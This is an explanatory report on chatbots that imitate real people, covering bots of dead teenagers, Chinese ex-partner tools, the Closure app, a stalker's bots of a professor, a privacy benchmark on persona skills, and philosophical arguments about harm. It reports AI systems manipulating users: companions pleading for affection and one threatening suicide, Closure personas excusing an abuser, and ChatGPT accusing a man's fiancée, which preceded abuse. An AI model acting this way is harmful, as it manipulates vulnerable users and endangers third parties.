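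Each of these bots is known because a journalist found it or because the person who found it told the press. Drew Crecente found the bot of his daughter through an alert he had kept running for years. Newspaper reporters found the bots of Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey, and Futurism found those of the shooting victims while investigating violent characters on the platform. Garcia found the bot of her son during her widely reported lawsuit against the company.

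These cases are a poor guide to how common such bots are. All of them were public, on one large platform, and represented people whose deaths had been in the news, so reporters had names to search for. A bot of someone who died in an ordinary car accident would attract far less attention. A bot that only its maker can open would not show up in a search, and a widower who made one of his late wife has no reason to call a journalist.

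The total number of bots also gives little indication of how many imitate dead people. Futurism, citing Adweek, put the number of characters on the platform at over 100 million in October 2024, and the company told Nolan that users were creating hundreds of thousands more every day. Even if bots of dead people were a tiny fraction of these, there could be thousands of them. Estimating the fraction would require drawing a random sample of characters and checking whom each one represents, which is difficult when the person is obscure or the name is wrong. If the maker of the Crecente bot had misspelt Jennifer's surname, her father would probably not have received an alert about it.

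## What is known about bots of exes, crushes and other living people?

A bot of an ex is usually kept in its maker's own files or account, and the ex has probably never heard of it. Relatives and reporters found the bots of dead teenagers because anyone could open them. The best-documented bots of a private living person are ones that a stalker in Massachusetts published to torment a woman he knew, and they became known because the police and the FBI investigated him.

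### Exes who were never told

The Chinese ex-partner bots began as the office tool described earlier, which imitates colleagues. Zhou Tianyi, the 24-year-old engineer who led the work, built it in late March 2026. He called it a whim that took him under four hours, according to Jiang's *Colleague Skill* (South China Morning Post, 2026). Within days it had nearly 15,000 stars on GitHub, according to Caixin's *How AI Is Mining Worker Data to Reshape the Labor Market* (2026). A star is roughly a bookmark, so the users who starred the tool had not necessarily tried it.

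Many of them may have treated the project as a grim joke. Jiang described it as a meme among young workers who feared losing their jobs to AI. Zhou promised on his project page to "turn cold goodbyes into warm skills", but people soon began talking about "refining colleagues", a phrase that likens co-workers to raw material. Zhou told the Caixin reporters, Qu and Han, that he had only wanted to preserve knowledge, not replace anyone.

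Other programmers then adapted the tool to private life. In the South China Morning Post article that ISPR reposted, Zhang wrote that Zhou had cautioned against using it to "copy" others. But titanwings, the GitHub account that hosts Zhou's project, released one of the early ex-partner tools, which seems to conflict with that warning. According to SourcePulse's catalogue entry *ex-skill by titanwings*, this tool was a week old in April, had 853 stars, and let a user create any number of exes. Zhou may have given his warning later or meant something narrower by copying.

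The better-known tool by therealXiaomanChu had 5,317 stars by late May, but SourcePulse's *ex-skill by therealXiaomanChu* shows that it gained only 516 of them in the preceding 30 days. About nine-tenths of the stars therefore predate Zhang's article of 2 May, and programmers' interest in the tool had already fallen when English-language readers heard of the trend. Stars are also a poor measure of use. A listing for *create-ex* shows 2,700 stars but 371 installations through one installer, though the true number may be higher because people can install the tool in other ways.

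Some buyers could not get the software to work themselves. Zhang reported that people paid 25 to 45 yuan, about four to seven US dollars, to have someone install it for them. One user spent a night training a bot of his ex-girlfriend and connected it to WeChat. When she "appeared" there, he wrote that all his efforts had been worth it.

Zhang quoted three other users, all unnamed, on what they had gained. One could "finally say the things I never got to say" and felt much better. Another realised after chatting with the bot that their former partner had not been as ideal as they remembered. The third uploaded thousands of messages and ended up going through another break-up, which she said helped her think about the relationship more rationally and move on.

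These benefits depend to different degrees on how closely the bot resembled the person. The first user needed someone to address, so a poor copy might have been enough. The second could have learned something about the ex from the bot only if it was accurate, but rereading the old messages to build it could have had the same effect. It is unclear whether the third user or the bot ended things, but she may have found the second ending easier to accept than the first because she could watch it and perhaps control it.

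Three satisfied users are weak evidence that the bots help. Someone who was still talking to a digital ex every night would have had less of a story to tell, and nobody followed up to see whether these users went back to the bots. Wider coverage did not add independent cases. TechRadar's *I thought AI girlfriends were unsettling* took its account of the trend from the South China Morning Post, and the entry in the OECD's international incident monitor, *AI-Generated Digital Exes Spark Privacy and Emotional Concerns in China* (2026), has the same date as Zhang's article. The OECD entry was written by an AI and notes no reported harm. But Zhang's article could hardly have revealed harm to an ex who had been copied, because she did not quote any.

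Most of the critics worried about the user. Wanqiu, the marriage consultant who did not regard a digital ex as cheating, suggested that couples could use one to reflect on past problems and strengthen their bond. But she also warned that users could become attached to the bot and find it harder to form a healthy relationship with a real partner. The technology writer Mike Elgan, quoted in ISPR's introduction to the repost, called such products "delusion-inducing" because many users may believe that the bot is a copy of the person. *Distilling Persons into Agents* raises the possibility that a bot meant to help someone process a break-up could keep the relationship from ever ending.

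None of these critics described anyone a bot had harmed, so their warnings are predictions, and the users' praise is anecdotal. The developers seem to have foreseen the same problem. According to SourcePulse, therealXiaomanChu's project advises people with an unhealthy obsession to seek professional help.

The ex got less attention, but the lawyer who spoke to Zhang objected on the ex's behalf. His warning about consent covered the ex's online posts as well as private chats. *Distilling Persons into Agents* notes that an ex-partner "definitely" never agreed to become a skill. Both objections apply whether or not the bot helped its maker.

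### Closure and its apologetic exes

A startup called Closure was already offering something similar, apparently in 2025. Its Reddit ads invited people who could not stop thinking about an ex to chat with "their AI version". According to 404 Media's *This Chatbot Promises to Help You Get Over That Ex*, Closure's founder, Anna Iokhimovich, said that a fiancé, a best friend and several recruiters had cut off contact with her without explanation, one recruiter after six rounds of interviews.

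Closure's users chose a type of relationship, such as a long-distance partner, a friend, a relative or a recruiter, and answered a few questions about how they had met the person, the person's age and how things had ended. They did not need to provide anyone's messages. Users then saw a notice that they were about to talk to an AI. The company used OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could not have had any information about most of these people beyond those answers.

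The reporter tried several personas, and each apologised and then quickly changed the subject. The bot imitating a man who had stopped texting her after one date said that he had been really into her but had panicked. When she suggested going out again, the bot said he would love to. The bot imitating a friend who had stopped answering her messages told her she had done nothing wrong, and asked what they could do to become close again.

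Iokhimovich explained that the company's basic instructions made each persona "apologetic, empathetic and not confronting in any way", so the bot was set up to apologise before the user had typed anything about the ex. A persona skill built from a cold man's messages may turn out cold, but a Closure bot of the same man would still apologise. The reporter doubted that this would help, since her real date could have had any number of reasons for not wanting a second date.

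One early reviewer disagreed. They felt surprisingly content after a Closure bot of their ex apologised and "explained himself", and planned to try it next with their parents, who had also stopped talking to them. The quotation marks are the reviewer's own, which suggests that they felt better even though they knew the explanation had not come from their ex.

The same instructions produced stranger results with violent partners. The reporter invented an ex named Earl who had threatened to murder her, and the bot opened by telling her how much it missed her. When she asked why he had abused her, it replied that he had never meant to hurt her but had felt trapped. A real abuser might well say this, but if a user described a real one, Closure would generate an excuse in his name without his knowledge, and perhaps against the user's interest.

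### Bosses, colleagues and crushes

Zhang wrote that some people gave the AI chat logs and notes from meetings with their boss so that it could analyse how the boss communicated and simulate situations at work. She did not name anyone who had done this, or any of the bosses. An employee could use such a bot to rehearse asking for a raise, and would have reason to keep it secret at work.

A popular tool exists for imitating colleagues, but there is little detail about whom people have copied with it. Jiang wrote that people had "supposedly" extracted the skills of ordinary office workers and put them online. Zhou and colleagues counted 215 skills from 165 contributors in the project's public gallery on 28 May 2026, but that total does not show how many represent private individuals. Zhou and colleagues treat the figures as evidence of how widely the skills are distributed, not how much people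 use them.

The bot of a crush on the colleague tool's introductory page is a demonstration, and nothing shows that it imitates a real person. The teaching assistant whom students insult in McIlroy-Young and colleagues' paper is part of a thought experiment. Bots of real crushes, classmates and teachers very likely exist, because someone with a crush on a classmate needs only a name and a few traits to make one. But these examples don't show how often people make such bots or what they do with them afterwards.

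Louismao8888's *create-current* is a tool for making a bot of a current partner from WeChat history, photos and social media posts. One way to start it is to say "I want to understand" the partner better. It had only nine stars, so few people seem to have noticed it. A partner could find out about such a bot more easily than an ex could, particularly if the couple live together. The maker could also ask the partner questions directly instead of using a bot.

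### The professor in Massachusetts

James Florence Jr., an IT professional from Plymouth, Massachusetts, harassed women he knew for 16 years. He stole their underwear, broke into their accounts, made fake nude pictures of them and posted the pictures with their names and addresses. He had more than a dozen victims and used 62 accounts to abuse and impersonate them, according to *Serial Cyberstalker Who Terrorized Women for 16 Years Sentenced to Nine Years* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, 2025).

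One victim was a university professor, whom the court documents call Victim 1. In the US Department of Justice's *Agreed Upon Statement of Facts* (2025), Florence admitted that he had used her name, image and personal information to create at least three chatbots on two platforms between about September 2023 and July 2024. The Guardian's *A man stalked a professor for six years* (2025) names the platforms as CrushOn.ai and JanitorAI, where users design chatbots for others to talk to. CrushOn.ai advertised unfiltered sexual chats but banned real-life images of people whom users knew personally.

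404 Media's *Stalker Allegedly Created AI Chatbot on NSFW Platform* reports, based on the original complaint, that Florence gave the bots the professor's date of birth, home address, job, education, hobbies and usual way of dressing, the names and jobs of her husband and a close friend, and the date of her mother's death. If a user asked where she lived, the chatbot could give her real address and add, "Why don't you come over?"

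The court documents are more cautious than the Guardian's headline, which said the chatbots lured strangers to the professor's home. The investigator who wrote the complaint based this exchange on a review of one bot's account information and a conversation with a chatbot administrator, and described what the bot could reply. Neither Florence's admission nor the prosecutors' press release mentions anyone coming to her home. She did receive dozens of distressing messages and calls from strangers who had seen her pictures and details online. But Florence had posted those pictures and details on at least 15 websites, so the strangers may not have found her through the chatbots.

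The bots could endanger her even if they were nothing like her, because the address was correct and the invitation gave a stranger a reason to use it. If he mistook the character for a real woman's profile, he might also have believed the invitation came from her.

The police search of Florence's home in September 2024 led to his arrest. In April 2025 he pleaded guilty to seven counts of cyberstalking and one of possessing child pornography, and on 23 July 2025 a federal judge in Boston sentenced him to nine years in prison and ten years of supervised release. The chatbots were part of the cyberstalking and not a separate charge, so the sentence gives little indication of how a court would treat someone who had only made the bots.

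The search also turned up a chatbot that Florence had not published. Screenshots of his Snapchat account showed that My AI, the app's built-in chatbot, looked strikingly like the professor in a picture she had posted on social media. The statement describes only the chatbot's appearance, so it is unclear whether Florence also had it speak as her. If he did, he had a private bot of her as well as the public ones, and she would probably never have learned of it if federal agents had not examined his devices.

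### Finding out by accident

A friend told one of Florence's other victims about a fake Facebook account in her name, and a family friend told another about an altered picture. Neither fake was a chatbot, but a public chatbot of someone who is not famous would probably be discovered similarly, when an acquaintance recognised the name or face. Brianna Ghey's mother presumably learned of the bot imitating her from the reporters who had found the one imitating her daughter, or from their articles.

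A third woman had considered Florence a close friend for much of nearly 20 years. After learning about the fake accounts, she became nervous even about going to the grocery store, because she might meet someone who thought they had talked to her online. This fear would be reasonable with a public chatbot, since any number of strangers might have had long conversations with it and she could not know what was in those conversations.

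A person has fewer ways to find out that a private bot is imitating them. The maker might confess, leave a laptop open, or start a new relationship with someone who reads the chats and tells the ex. None of these is very likely for the woman in the invented example, whose ex-boyfriend lives elsewhere and no longer writes to her.

### Why nobody can count the private bots

None of the available figures measures how many people have made a private bot of someone they know. The stars count interested programmers, the installation figure counts copies of a tool, and the gallery counts bots that their makers chose to publish. One person might install a tool and never use it, while another might make bots of four exes. Someone who asks a general assistant to talk like an ex would not appear in any of these figures.

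These bots are even harder to count when their files are private. Zhou and colleagues recommend that relationship skills not be public by default, which would mean that neither the ex nor a researcher could find one by searching. The company that runs the model may receive the text, but a nickname and some shared memories could just as well belong to a fictional character.

Researchers could ask people anonymously whether they have ever made such a bot. Some would lie, and others might not count a single evening of role-play, but the answers would still give a rough minimum. Asking people whether anyone has made a bot of them would work much worse, because people who hadn't been told would answer no.

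## What harm can such a bot do, and to whom?

John Stuart Mill wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use power over someone against their will only "to prevent harm to others". His harm principle limits what the law may compel. The harm-based criterion applies the same idea to the moral question of whether making the bot is wrong at all. This is a stronger claim than Mill's, since one could think the woman with the bot of her ex behaved badly and still want the law to leave her alone.

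### The criterion at its strongest

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law* notes that Mill gave no general definition of harm. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg supplied one in *Harm and Self-Interest*, where he treated harm as the invasion of an interest and said that people have an interest in whatever they stand to gain or lose by. Some interests, such as health and enough money, matter to people whatever else they want. Others come from long-term aims, such as raising a family. A passing wish does not create an interest, so thwarting it causes disappointment but no harm. Feinberg later added that the setback must result from wrongful conduct. A tennis player who loses a final to a better opponent is worse off, but the opponent has not harmed her in this sense.

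This definition makes the criterion more plausible. The criterion can rule out a bot that has hurt nobody so far, if its maker took an unreasonable risk with someone's health, safety, money, reputation or relationships. It does not rule out a bot merely because the ex would dislike it or newspaper readers find it creepy.

But if the bot is wrongful only because the ex did not consent, requiring wrongful conduct makes the criterion depend on a rival view. Its defenders do better to say that a maker acts wrongfully when her reasons do not justify the risk she imposes on someone else. They also have to be careful about what they count as an interest. Derek Parfit, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, included being "deprived of dignity" among the things that might be bad for a person whether or not the person minds. If dignity counts as an interest, the dignitary objection becomes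 a claim about harm and no longer competes with the criterion.

### What the imitated person stands to lose

The imitated person may find the bot and be distressed. Zhang quoted no ex who had found one, so the nearest evidence for a private bot of a living person is a case in which someone found a chatbot conversation about herself. Bustle's *ChatGPT Encouraged My Partner To Break Up With Me* describes how Lindsey Hall borrowed her sleeping boyfriend's computer to finish an email, opened ChatGPT to check the tone, and saw a conversation in the sidebar labelled "relationship issues and uncertainty". For nearly two months he had been telling the chatbot his doubts about her looks and her past. They broke up for good a few months later. Much of what hurt her was his opinion of her, which a bot of an ex need not reveal. But she found the chat by accident, on a computer whose password he had given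 her, and someone could find a bot of themselves the same way.

On Feinberg's account, months of anxiety after such a discovery would be a harm because they set back the person's health, while a miserable evening would be only a hurt.

Other people may believe false things the bot says. *Digital Doppelgangers* (Methuku and Myakala, 2025) warns of damaged reputations and identity theft, but it extrapolates from deepfakes and describes no bot that caused either. The worry is more credible because, in the experiment where friends chatted with an imitator of a man they knew, most did not suspect it was an AI. However, the experiment did not test whether they would believe something damaging about him. If only the maker reads what the bot says, the maker is the person most likely to believe it.

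A chatbot's claims about a private person can be dangerous to that person. Harrison Dupré's *AI Delusions Are Leading to Domestic Abuse, Harassment, and Stalking* describes a man who turned to ChatGPT for "therapy" in mid-2024, when he and his fiancée were having trouble in their relationship. He spent hours a day typing in what she said and did, and the replies included diagnoses of personality disorders and accusations that she was hiding her real feelings. He sent her screenshots and asked, "Why would it say this about you, if this is not true?" She said that he pushed her to the ground several times and once punched her. After he moved out, he posted videos about her daily, along with intimate images of her and the names and ages of her children.

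ChatGPT was commenting on the woman, not imitating her. One case cannot show that the man would have left her alone without it, though he had no history of abuse that she knew of. A bot speaking in her voice might have been worse, because he could have mistaken its words for a confession from her.

Imitation bots are documented to have helped a stalker in one case, in Massachusetts, where the bots could give out a professor's home address. The evidence on sexual material is less direct. That stalker and the man in Harrison Dupré's article both spread sexual images of women they knew, but neither is known to have got them from an imitation bot. Explicit chats or pictures from a private bot might spread in the same way, since a maker who wanted revenge would already have them, but this is conjecture.

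A maker may also come to expect the real person to behave like the bot. A man whose bot of a colleague always welcomes his advances may read her politeness at work as encouragement. This too is conjecture. The closest documented behaviour is the fiancé's demands for explanations, but those concerned a chatbot's opinions, not what it said while imitating his partner. The risk is probably greater with a colleague or current partner than with an ex in another city, whom the maker may never meet again.

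### Relatives, new partners and the maker

Relatives' distress is the best-documented harm because of the cases in which parents found bots of their dead children. On Feinberg's account, the parents' distress counts for more than a stranger's because a loving parent has a lasting stake in the child's good, so whoever harms the child harms the parent too. A stranger who reads about the bots may feel sorry for the families, but is only unhappy on their behalf.

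If the dead can no longer be harmed, that argument fails for a murdered daughter, and the harm to her parent must have some other basis. For Drew Crecente, there are at least two possible bases, his own health and his work for the organisation he founded in Jennifer's name. That work gives him a long-term stake in how people hear about her.

For the maker, the main worries are dependence and grief that never ends. Highload's *Цифрові клони колишніх партнерів* (2026), a Ukrainian article on the ex-partner tools, reports psychotherapist Amy Sutton's argument that a break-up is a form of grief, and that the loss is harder to accept because the other person is still alive but out of reach. In her view, a copy can feed each stage of that grief. The maker can pretend that nobody left, vent her anger, or treat a reconciliation with the bot as a sign that a real one is possible. The maker also needs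 to strengthen her ties with other people and rebuild a sense of herself outside the relationship, which the bot does not help her do.

Highload also compares the bots to the "empty chair" exercise, in which a therapy client tells an imagined person what was left unsaid. A therapist guides the client towards a goal, whereas a chatbot partner is built to hold the user's attention. That criticism fits commercial companion apps better than a free persona skill, whose developer gains little from long conversations. The article relies on expert opinion and does not include any measurements of users' grief.

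Research on AI companions in general provides some evidence that users can become dependent on them. IBTimes UK's *AI Breakups Are Leaving People Totally Shattered* reports on two preprints from 2026. University of Washington researchers studied 16 young adults in romantic relationships with AI companions and recorded companions pleading for affection. One companion generated a suicide threat after its user suggested ending the relationship. A team led by Carnegie Mellon analysed 2,782 Reddit posts and interviewed 16 people who had struggled to stop using companions. This second study shows that dependence happens, but not how often, because the researchers chose people who had the problem. Neither study covered bots that imitate real people. A bot that imitates an ex could be harder to give up, because the user was attached to the ex before the bot existed.

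A new partner can suffer as well. Origo's *Ez már beteg* (2026), a Hungarian article, relays a warning that talking to a chatbot that imitates an ex may amount to emotional cheating unless it is mere nostalgia. The documented case, reported in IBTimes UK, involves fictional characters rather than an ex. A woman in Seattle hid her Character.ai chats, which sometimes took six to eight hours a day, until her boyfriend found them on her laptop. She said the chats contributed to the breakdown of the relationship.

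Mill would not let the law protect the woman from herself. Under the moral criterion, her dependence can still count as a reason against making the bot, but that reason is prudential and gives her ex no grounds for complaint.

### How much does a persona skill leak?

The last way such a bot can do harm is by leaking private facts. The Massachusetts bots are an example of this among public bots, and their maker wanted the facts to get out. For persona skills, *When Agents Learn to Be You* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) reports an experiment that used a new benchmark, AntiSkillBench, to measure what a skill gives away and whether the person it describes could prevent this.

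They describe the process in three steps. A person *u* has a set of personal facts and habits, *P*, and leaves behind conversations *T* = {*t*₁, …, *t*ₙ}. A distillation procedure *D* turns the conversations into a skill, *s* = *D*(*T*). An agent *A* that has loaded the skill answers a request *x* with *y* = *A*(*x*; *s*). An attacker trying to recover or reproduce *P* may be able to read *s* itself, or may only be able to send requests and read the replies. In the woman's case, somebody who copied her folder would have *s*, while a friend she let chat with the bot would see only *y*.

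Three scores measure the risk. Skill Coverage is the share of a person's recorded traits that an AI judge finds in the skill file. Field QA is the share of fixed questions about the person, such as their age or occupation, that the agent answers correctly. VocabGain measures imitation by counting how often the agent's text contains expressions typical of the person:

VocabGain = (*r*<sub>skill</sub> − *r*<sub>none</sub>) / (*r*<sub>profile</sub> − *r*<sub>none</sub>)

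Here *r* is the rate at which such expressions appear when the agent has the skill, no persona, or the person's full profile. A score of 0 per cent means the skill brings the agent no closer to the person than having no persona, and 100 per cent means it works as well as the full profile.

Xiang and colleagues invented 50 people and wrote a profile of each, covering demographics, background, personality and communication style. They then had a model generate 50 three-round conversations between each person and an AI assistant. They distilled these in three ways: in one step, in three stages, and with a procedure modelled on the persona half of the colleague tool. They repeated this with GPT 5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash.

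Across the nine combinations, the skills covered between 55 and 66 per cent of the traits, and the agents answered between 43 and 56 per cent of the questions correctly. VocabGain reached 40 per cent with Gemini. With GPT 5.4, the files captured 88 to 92 per cent of the communication-style traits but only 2 to 19 per cent of the demographic ones, such as name and birthplace. In a side test with five of the profiles, a tenth of the conversations still gave 50 per cent coverage, compared with 63 per cent for all of them.

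These figures need caution. The prompt that generated the conversations required each characteristic to show through in at least five of a person's questions, so the material may reveal more than ordinary chats do. GPT 5.4 also judged the skills, including its own. The researchers give no Field QA score for an agent without a skill. One set of files contained 2.4 per cent of the demographic traits, yet the agents using them answered 29 per cent of the demographic questions correctly. The agents may have inferred some of those answers from other traits and guessed others by luck.

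The benchmark also measures whether information is exposed, not whether the exposure does harm. It counts a habit of opening with "to be fair" as leaked information, just as it counts an occupation. It doesn't test for the details in a real archive that might hurt people most if leaked, such as a sister's medication or a friend's secret.

### Defences and what they cost

All the defences change the conversations before anyone distils them. Sanitisation rewrites each message in one of five neutral styles as the person sends it, and removes personal details the task does not need. Obfuscation adds a false statement after the conversation ends. For example, a project management student claims to be an engineer in the petrochemical industry. The table gives the overall scores for GPT 5.4, in per cent.

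| Distillation | Defence | Skill Coverage | Field QA | VocabGain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | None | 63.6 | 54.2 | 29.4 |
| | Sanitisation | 51.7 | 40.6 | 9.0 |
| | Obfuscation | 58.8 | 46.4 | 21.8 |
| Three stages | None | 66.2 | 56.0 | 31.3 |
| | Sanitisation | 51.7 | 47.5 | 9.7 |
| | Obfuscation | 59.0 | 53.4 | 35.1 |
| Colleague tool | None | 55.2 | 50.2 | 19.4 |
| | Sanitisation | 48.3 | 44.6 | 14.4 |
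| | Obfuscation | 52.6 | 48.3 | 20.9 |

Sanitisation worked better, mainly by hiding how the person writes. With one-step distillation, VocabGain for communication style fell from 87 to 6.5 per cent, while coverage of personality fell only from 76 to 70. Obfuscation helped less. In two of the three settings, the imitation scored slightly higher with it than without it.

The researchers also tried a watermark, which cannot prevent copying but can later show that somebody copied the person. They planted an odd habit in the conversations, such as adding "deadline brain today" when asking the assistant to check a number. With GPT 5.4, a judge found the habit in at least 96 per cent of the skills made in one step or three stages, whether the researchers planted it during the conversation or afterwards. Under the colleague procedure, the judge found it in at most 40 per cent, and the agents never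 displayed the habit when they should have. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the habit survived in at least 90 per cent of the files under every procedure.

Xiang and colleagues did not measure how much worse the assistant's answers become when it receives sanitised messages, which is the best defence. Based on their estimates, an attacker would pay about $1.40 to make one skill with GPT 5.4.

The defences are nearly useless for someone copied by an ex. The boyfriend would have had to write to his girlfriend in neutral prose for four years, or end their conversations with lies about his job. The bot's maker is best placed to limit a leak, because she can leave secrets out of the files and delete the files when she is done.

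### A thousand private bots

A private bot usually does no damage unless somebody discovers it, so the criterion has to account for risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people each keep a private bot of an ex. Each ex has a 2 per cent chance of discovering the bot, a discovery does 100 units of harm, and each maker gains 3 units of comfort, net of any harm to herself.

On average, 20 exes find out and suffer 2,000 units of harm in total, while the makers gain 3,000, so the net benefit is 1,000. In general, the net benefit is *N*(*B* − *pS*), where *N* is the number of bots, *B* the benefit to each maker, *p* the chance of discovery and *S* the severity of the harm. It is negative when *p* exceeds *B*/*S*, which here is 3 per cent.

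| Chance of discovery | Expected discoveries | Expected harm | Benefit | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5 | 500 | 3,000 | +2,500 |
| 2% | 20 | 2,000 | 3,000 | +1,000 |
| 3% | 30 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 0 |
| 5% | 50 | 5,000 | 3,000 | −2,000 |

Nobody knows the real discovery rate, and raising the estimate from 2 to 5 per cent turns a net benefit into a net harm. The result also depends on how one weighs the two sides. It seems unfair to let the makers' comfort simply cancel the harm to their exes. If harm to an ex counts double, it outweighs the comfort even at 2 per cent, by 4,000 to 3,000. But refusing to let any benefit offset harm would go too far, because it would also make it wrong to keep a diary that an ex might someday read.

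If 5 per cent of the 1,000 makers harmed their exes, 950 would do no harm. A rule against all 1,000 could still be justified, because none of them can tell in advance whether she will be among the 50 who do harm, and each imposes the same risk. For the same reason, drunk drivers who would have got home safely have no good complaint against a drink-driving law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the legal philosopher Les Green for the related point that there can be reasons to adopt an absolute rule even when the reasons behind it have exceptions.

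Feinberg's version of the harm principle adds that preventing harm supports a criminal ban only if there is probably no other means that is equally effective and does no more damage to other values. If storing the bot offline and deleting it after a month cut the rate of discovery from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent, a rule requiring this would prevent nine-tenths of the expected harm and might preserve most of the comfort the bot provides. A ban might prevent the rest of the harm, but enforcing it would mean searching people's private chats.

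### If the bot is certain to stay hidden

If the ex has no chance of discovering the bot (*p* = 0), the expected harm to him is zero. The bot then passes the criterion as long as it harms nobody else, however the woman used it. This assumes that a setback can't harm him without affecting his experience, which is disputed.

The criterion's defenders also reply, on practical grounds, that nobody can be certain beforehand. The boyfriend who lent Lindsey Hall his password presumably did not expect her to read his chats. Companies are no more predictable. According to Antena 3's *„Tremuram, plângeam, respiram greu*, Character.ai filed for bankruptcy in the United States in mid-October 2026. There is no report that this exposed anyone's conversations, but people who had confided in its bots for years could hardly have known who would end up controlling the records.

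The reply is sound advice for anyone deciding whether to make a bot. It also lets defenders criticise a maker who was merely lucky, just as we can criticise a drunk driver who got home safely. But it makes the wrong only as large as the risk. If a woman runs a bot of her ex on her own computer, tells nobody and wipes the disk after a week, there is very little risk, so by this reasoning he has almost nothing to object to. Anyone who thinks his objection is still as strong needs a reason other than the chance that he will find out.

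## Can a bot harm someone who never learns of it?

A bot that imitates a private person might harm them even if they never find out. Many people would reply that what you don't know can't hurt you. Philosophers call the careful version of that saying the experience requirement. *Posthumous Harm* (Heathwood, 2025) states it as the thesis that nothing is good or bad for someone unless it makes their experiences different from what they would have been without it.

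Under this requirement, an event can harm someone who never learns of it. If a bot leaked a man's secret and he lost his job without ever hearing why, the bot could still count as harming him, because his year would otherwise have gone differently. The requirement rules out harm only when nothing in the person's experience changes, as with the undiscovered bot in the example. That man has the same days, worries and conversation at the wedding whether or not his ex-girlfriend made the bot.

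The case for the requirement starts with the difficulty of locating the harm. The philosopher Shelly Kagan, whom Heathwood quotes, asked how anything could benefit a person if it never alters her at all, and one can ask the same about harm. A broken leg or a bad year affects whoever has it, but the bot has no effect on any hour of the man's life, including his private thoughts. The requirement also ties harm to what people most dislike about it, which is having to live through it. Without the requirement, a man could be harmed a thousand times with no difference to any of his days, and die healthy and content at eighty-five.

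### The man betrayed behind his back

Nagel (1970) gave a well-known counterexample to the experience requirement in *Death*. A man's friends betray him and ridicule him behind his back, and people who despise him are polite to his face, but he never suffers from it. The requirement implies that none of this is a misfortune for him, which Nagel took as a reason to doubt the requirement.

Nagel also argued that the man would be miserable if he found out. He thought the natural view was that finding out hurts because the betrayal was already bad. A defender of the requirement has to say instead that the betrayal is bad because finding out about it hurts. Only the natural view makes the man's misery reasonable. If nothing bad had happened to him until he heard the news, he might as well blame whoever told him, since he would have no loss to be miserable about.

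Suppose a friend tells the ex-boyfriend about the bot at the wedding, and he is upset. By Nagel's reasoning, he is upset about something that was already bad for him years earlier, while the woman was typing. But people can also be upset by news of things that were never bad for them. A couple may be horrified to learn that someone was murdered in their bedroom before they moved in, yet it hardly follows that the nights they had already spent there were bad for them. The man's distress shows that he thinks something bad happened, but he could be mistaken, or she could have wronged him without harming him.

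His situation also differs from that of Nagel's man, who wrongly believes that the people he spends his life with are loyal friends. The ex knows that the relationship is over and has no particular belief about what she does in the evenings. She betrayed his trust if she built the bot from things he told her in confidence, and she ridiculed him behind his back if she made it grovel so that she could laugh at him. But she did neither if she made the bot from a few adjectives and used it to say goodbye.

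The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined another counterexample to the experience requirement, a machine that stimulates the user's brain so that they seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend while they float in a tank. According to Heathwood, many people judge that a real life would be better for them than a life on the machine that felt identical. But on the machine, nearly everything the user cares about is false. One can agree that this makes a life worse and still doubt that a single chatbot the person never learns of does.

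Defenders of the requirement also question the intuitions behind such cases. Ernest Partridge, for example, doubted that anyone can fully imagine a wrong with no effects. We keep half expecting the news to reach the victim, and we know something the victim does not. Both could distort how people judge the woman's bot. A reader who pictures the wedding may feel embarrassed for the man, although he knows of nothing to be embarrassed about. This probably explains some of the reaction to Nagel's case, but it may not explain all of it, since many people would prefer that their friends not mock them in secret, even if they were guaranteed never to find out.

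### What theories of well-being imply

In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Parfit (1984) sorted theories of well-being into three groups. Hedonists hold that the best life for someone is the happiest one. Desire theorists hold that the best life is the one that best fulfils the person's desires. Objective list theorists hold that certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them.

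A hedonist would say that the undiscovered bot does the man no harm. Parfit also describes a subtler hedonism, which ranks experiences by how much the person prefers them, but it still counts only preferences about what people can detect in their own minds. A man who badly wants nobody to copy him, and wrongly believes that nobody has, is not harmed on either version. The woman's comfort counts in full, so a hedonist would judge her bot good overall, even if she had spent those evenings happily insulting it. A hedonist could still call that habit risky without saying that it harmed him.

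Desire theories can give a different answer, because an event can go against what a person wants without the person noticing. On the simplest version, if the man wants nobody to imitate him, the bot harms him from the first evening. If the bot doesn't conflict with anything he wants, it doesn't harm him, however cruelly she uses it.

On some desire theories, such as the one in Forrester (2023), *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism*, a defeated desire affects the man's well-being only if he is aware that it has been defeated, so a bot he never discovers does not harm him by defeating his desire. Accepting a desire theory is therefore not enough to show that the bot harms him.

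On an objective list theory, the answer depends on how the woman makes and uses the bot. Parfit's examples of things that might be bad for people include betrayal, slander, deception and loss of dignity. Using the man's confidences could count as betrayal. Slander normally needs an audience, and the only audience here is the woman. She does not deceive the man, because she tells him nothing. A bot that begs for forgiveness whenever she insults it might deprive him of dignity, but one that listens to a goodbye probably would not. Parfit's list also includes enjoying sadistic pleasure, so an abusive bot could make the woman's own life worse even if she enjoyed using it.

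These theories face the objection that a person's good should have some connection with what that person cares about. Heathwood quotes the philosopher Peter Railton, who thought that an account without this connection would be "intolerably alienated". If the man learned everything about the bot, laughed and said he didn't mind, an objective list theorist might still have to say that it had been bad for him. Parfit suggested that what is good for someone may have to be both worthwhile and wanted. A matching view of harm would get around the objection, because degrading treatment would be bad for the man only if he also wanted to avoid it.

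### Is the wish about his own life?

Parfit rejected the simplest desire theory because it counts desires about remote matters. In his example, he meets a stranger with an apparently fatal disease, strongly wants the stranger to recover, and never sees him again. The stranger recovers without Parfit's knowledge. This does not plausibly make Parfit's own life go better. He then considered a narrower view, the Success Theory, which counts only a person's desires about their own life.

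It is not always obvious which desires the Success Theory counts. Parfit imagines that he is an exile with no news of his children. If an avalanche kills one of them, his wish that their lives go well is not fulfilled, but the theory does not count this as bad for him, because the wish was about them. If their lives go badly because of mistakes he made in raising them, the theory does count this as bad for him, because he wanted to be a successful parent and was not one.

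A sceptic could group the man's wish not to be imitated with the avalanche example. The bot exists on the woman's laptop, and the only change for him is that a new statement about him becomes true. Parfit warns against counting such changes. When Parfit cuts his cheek while shaving, it becomes true of Confucius that he lived on a planet where someone later cut a cheek, but nothing has happened to Confucius.

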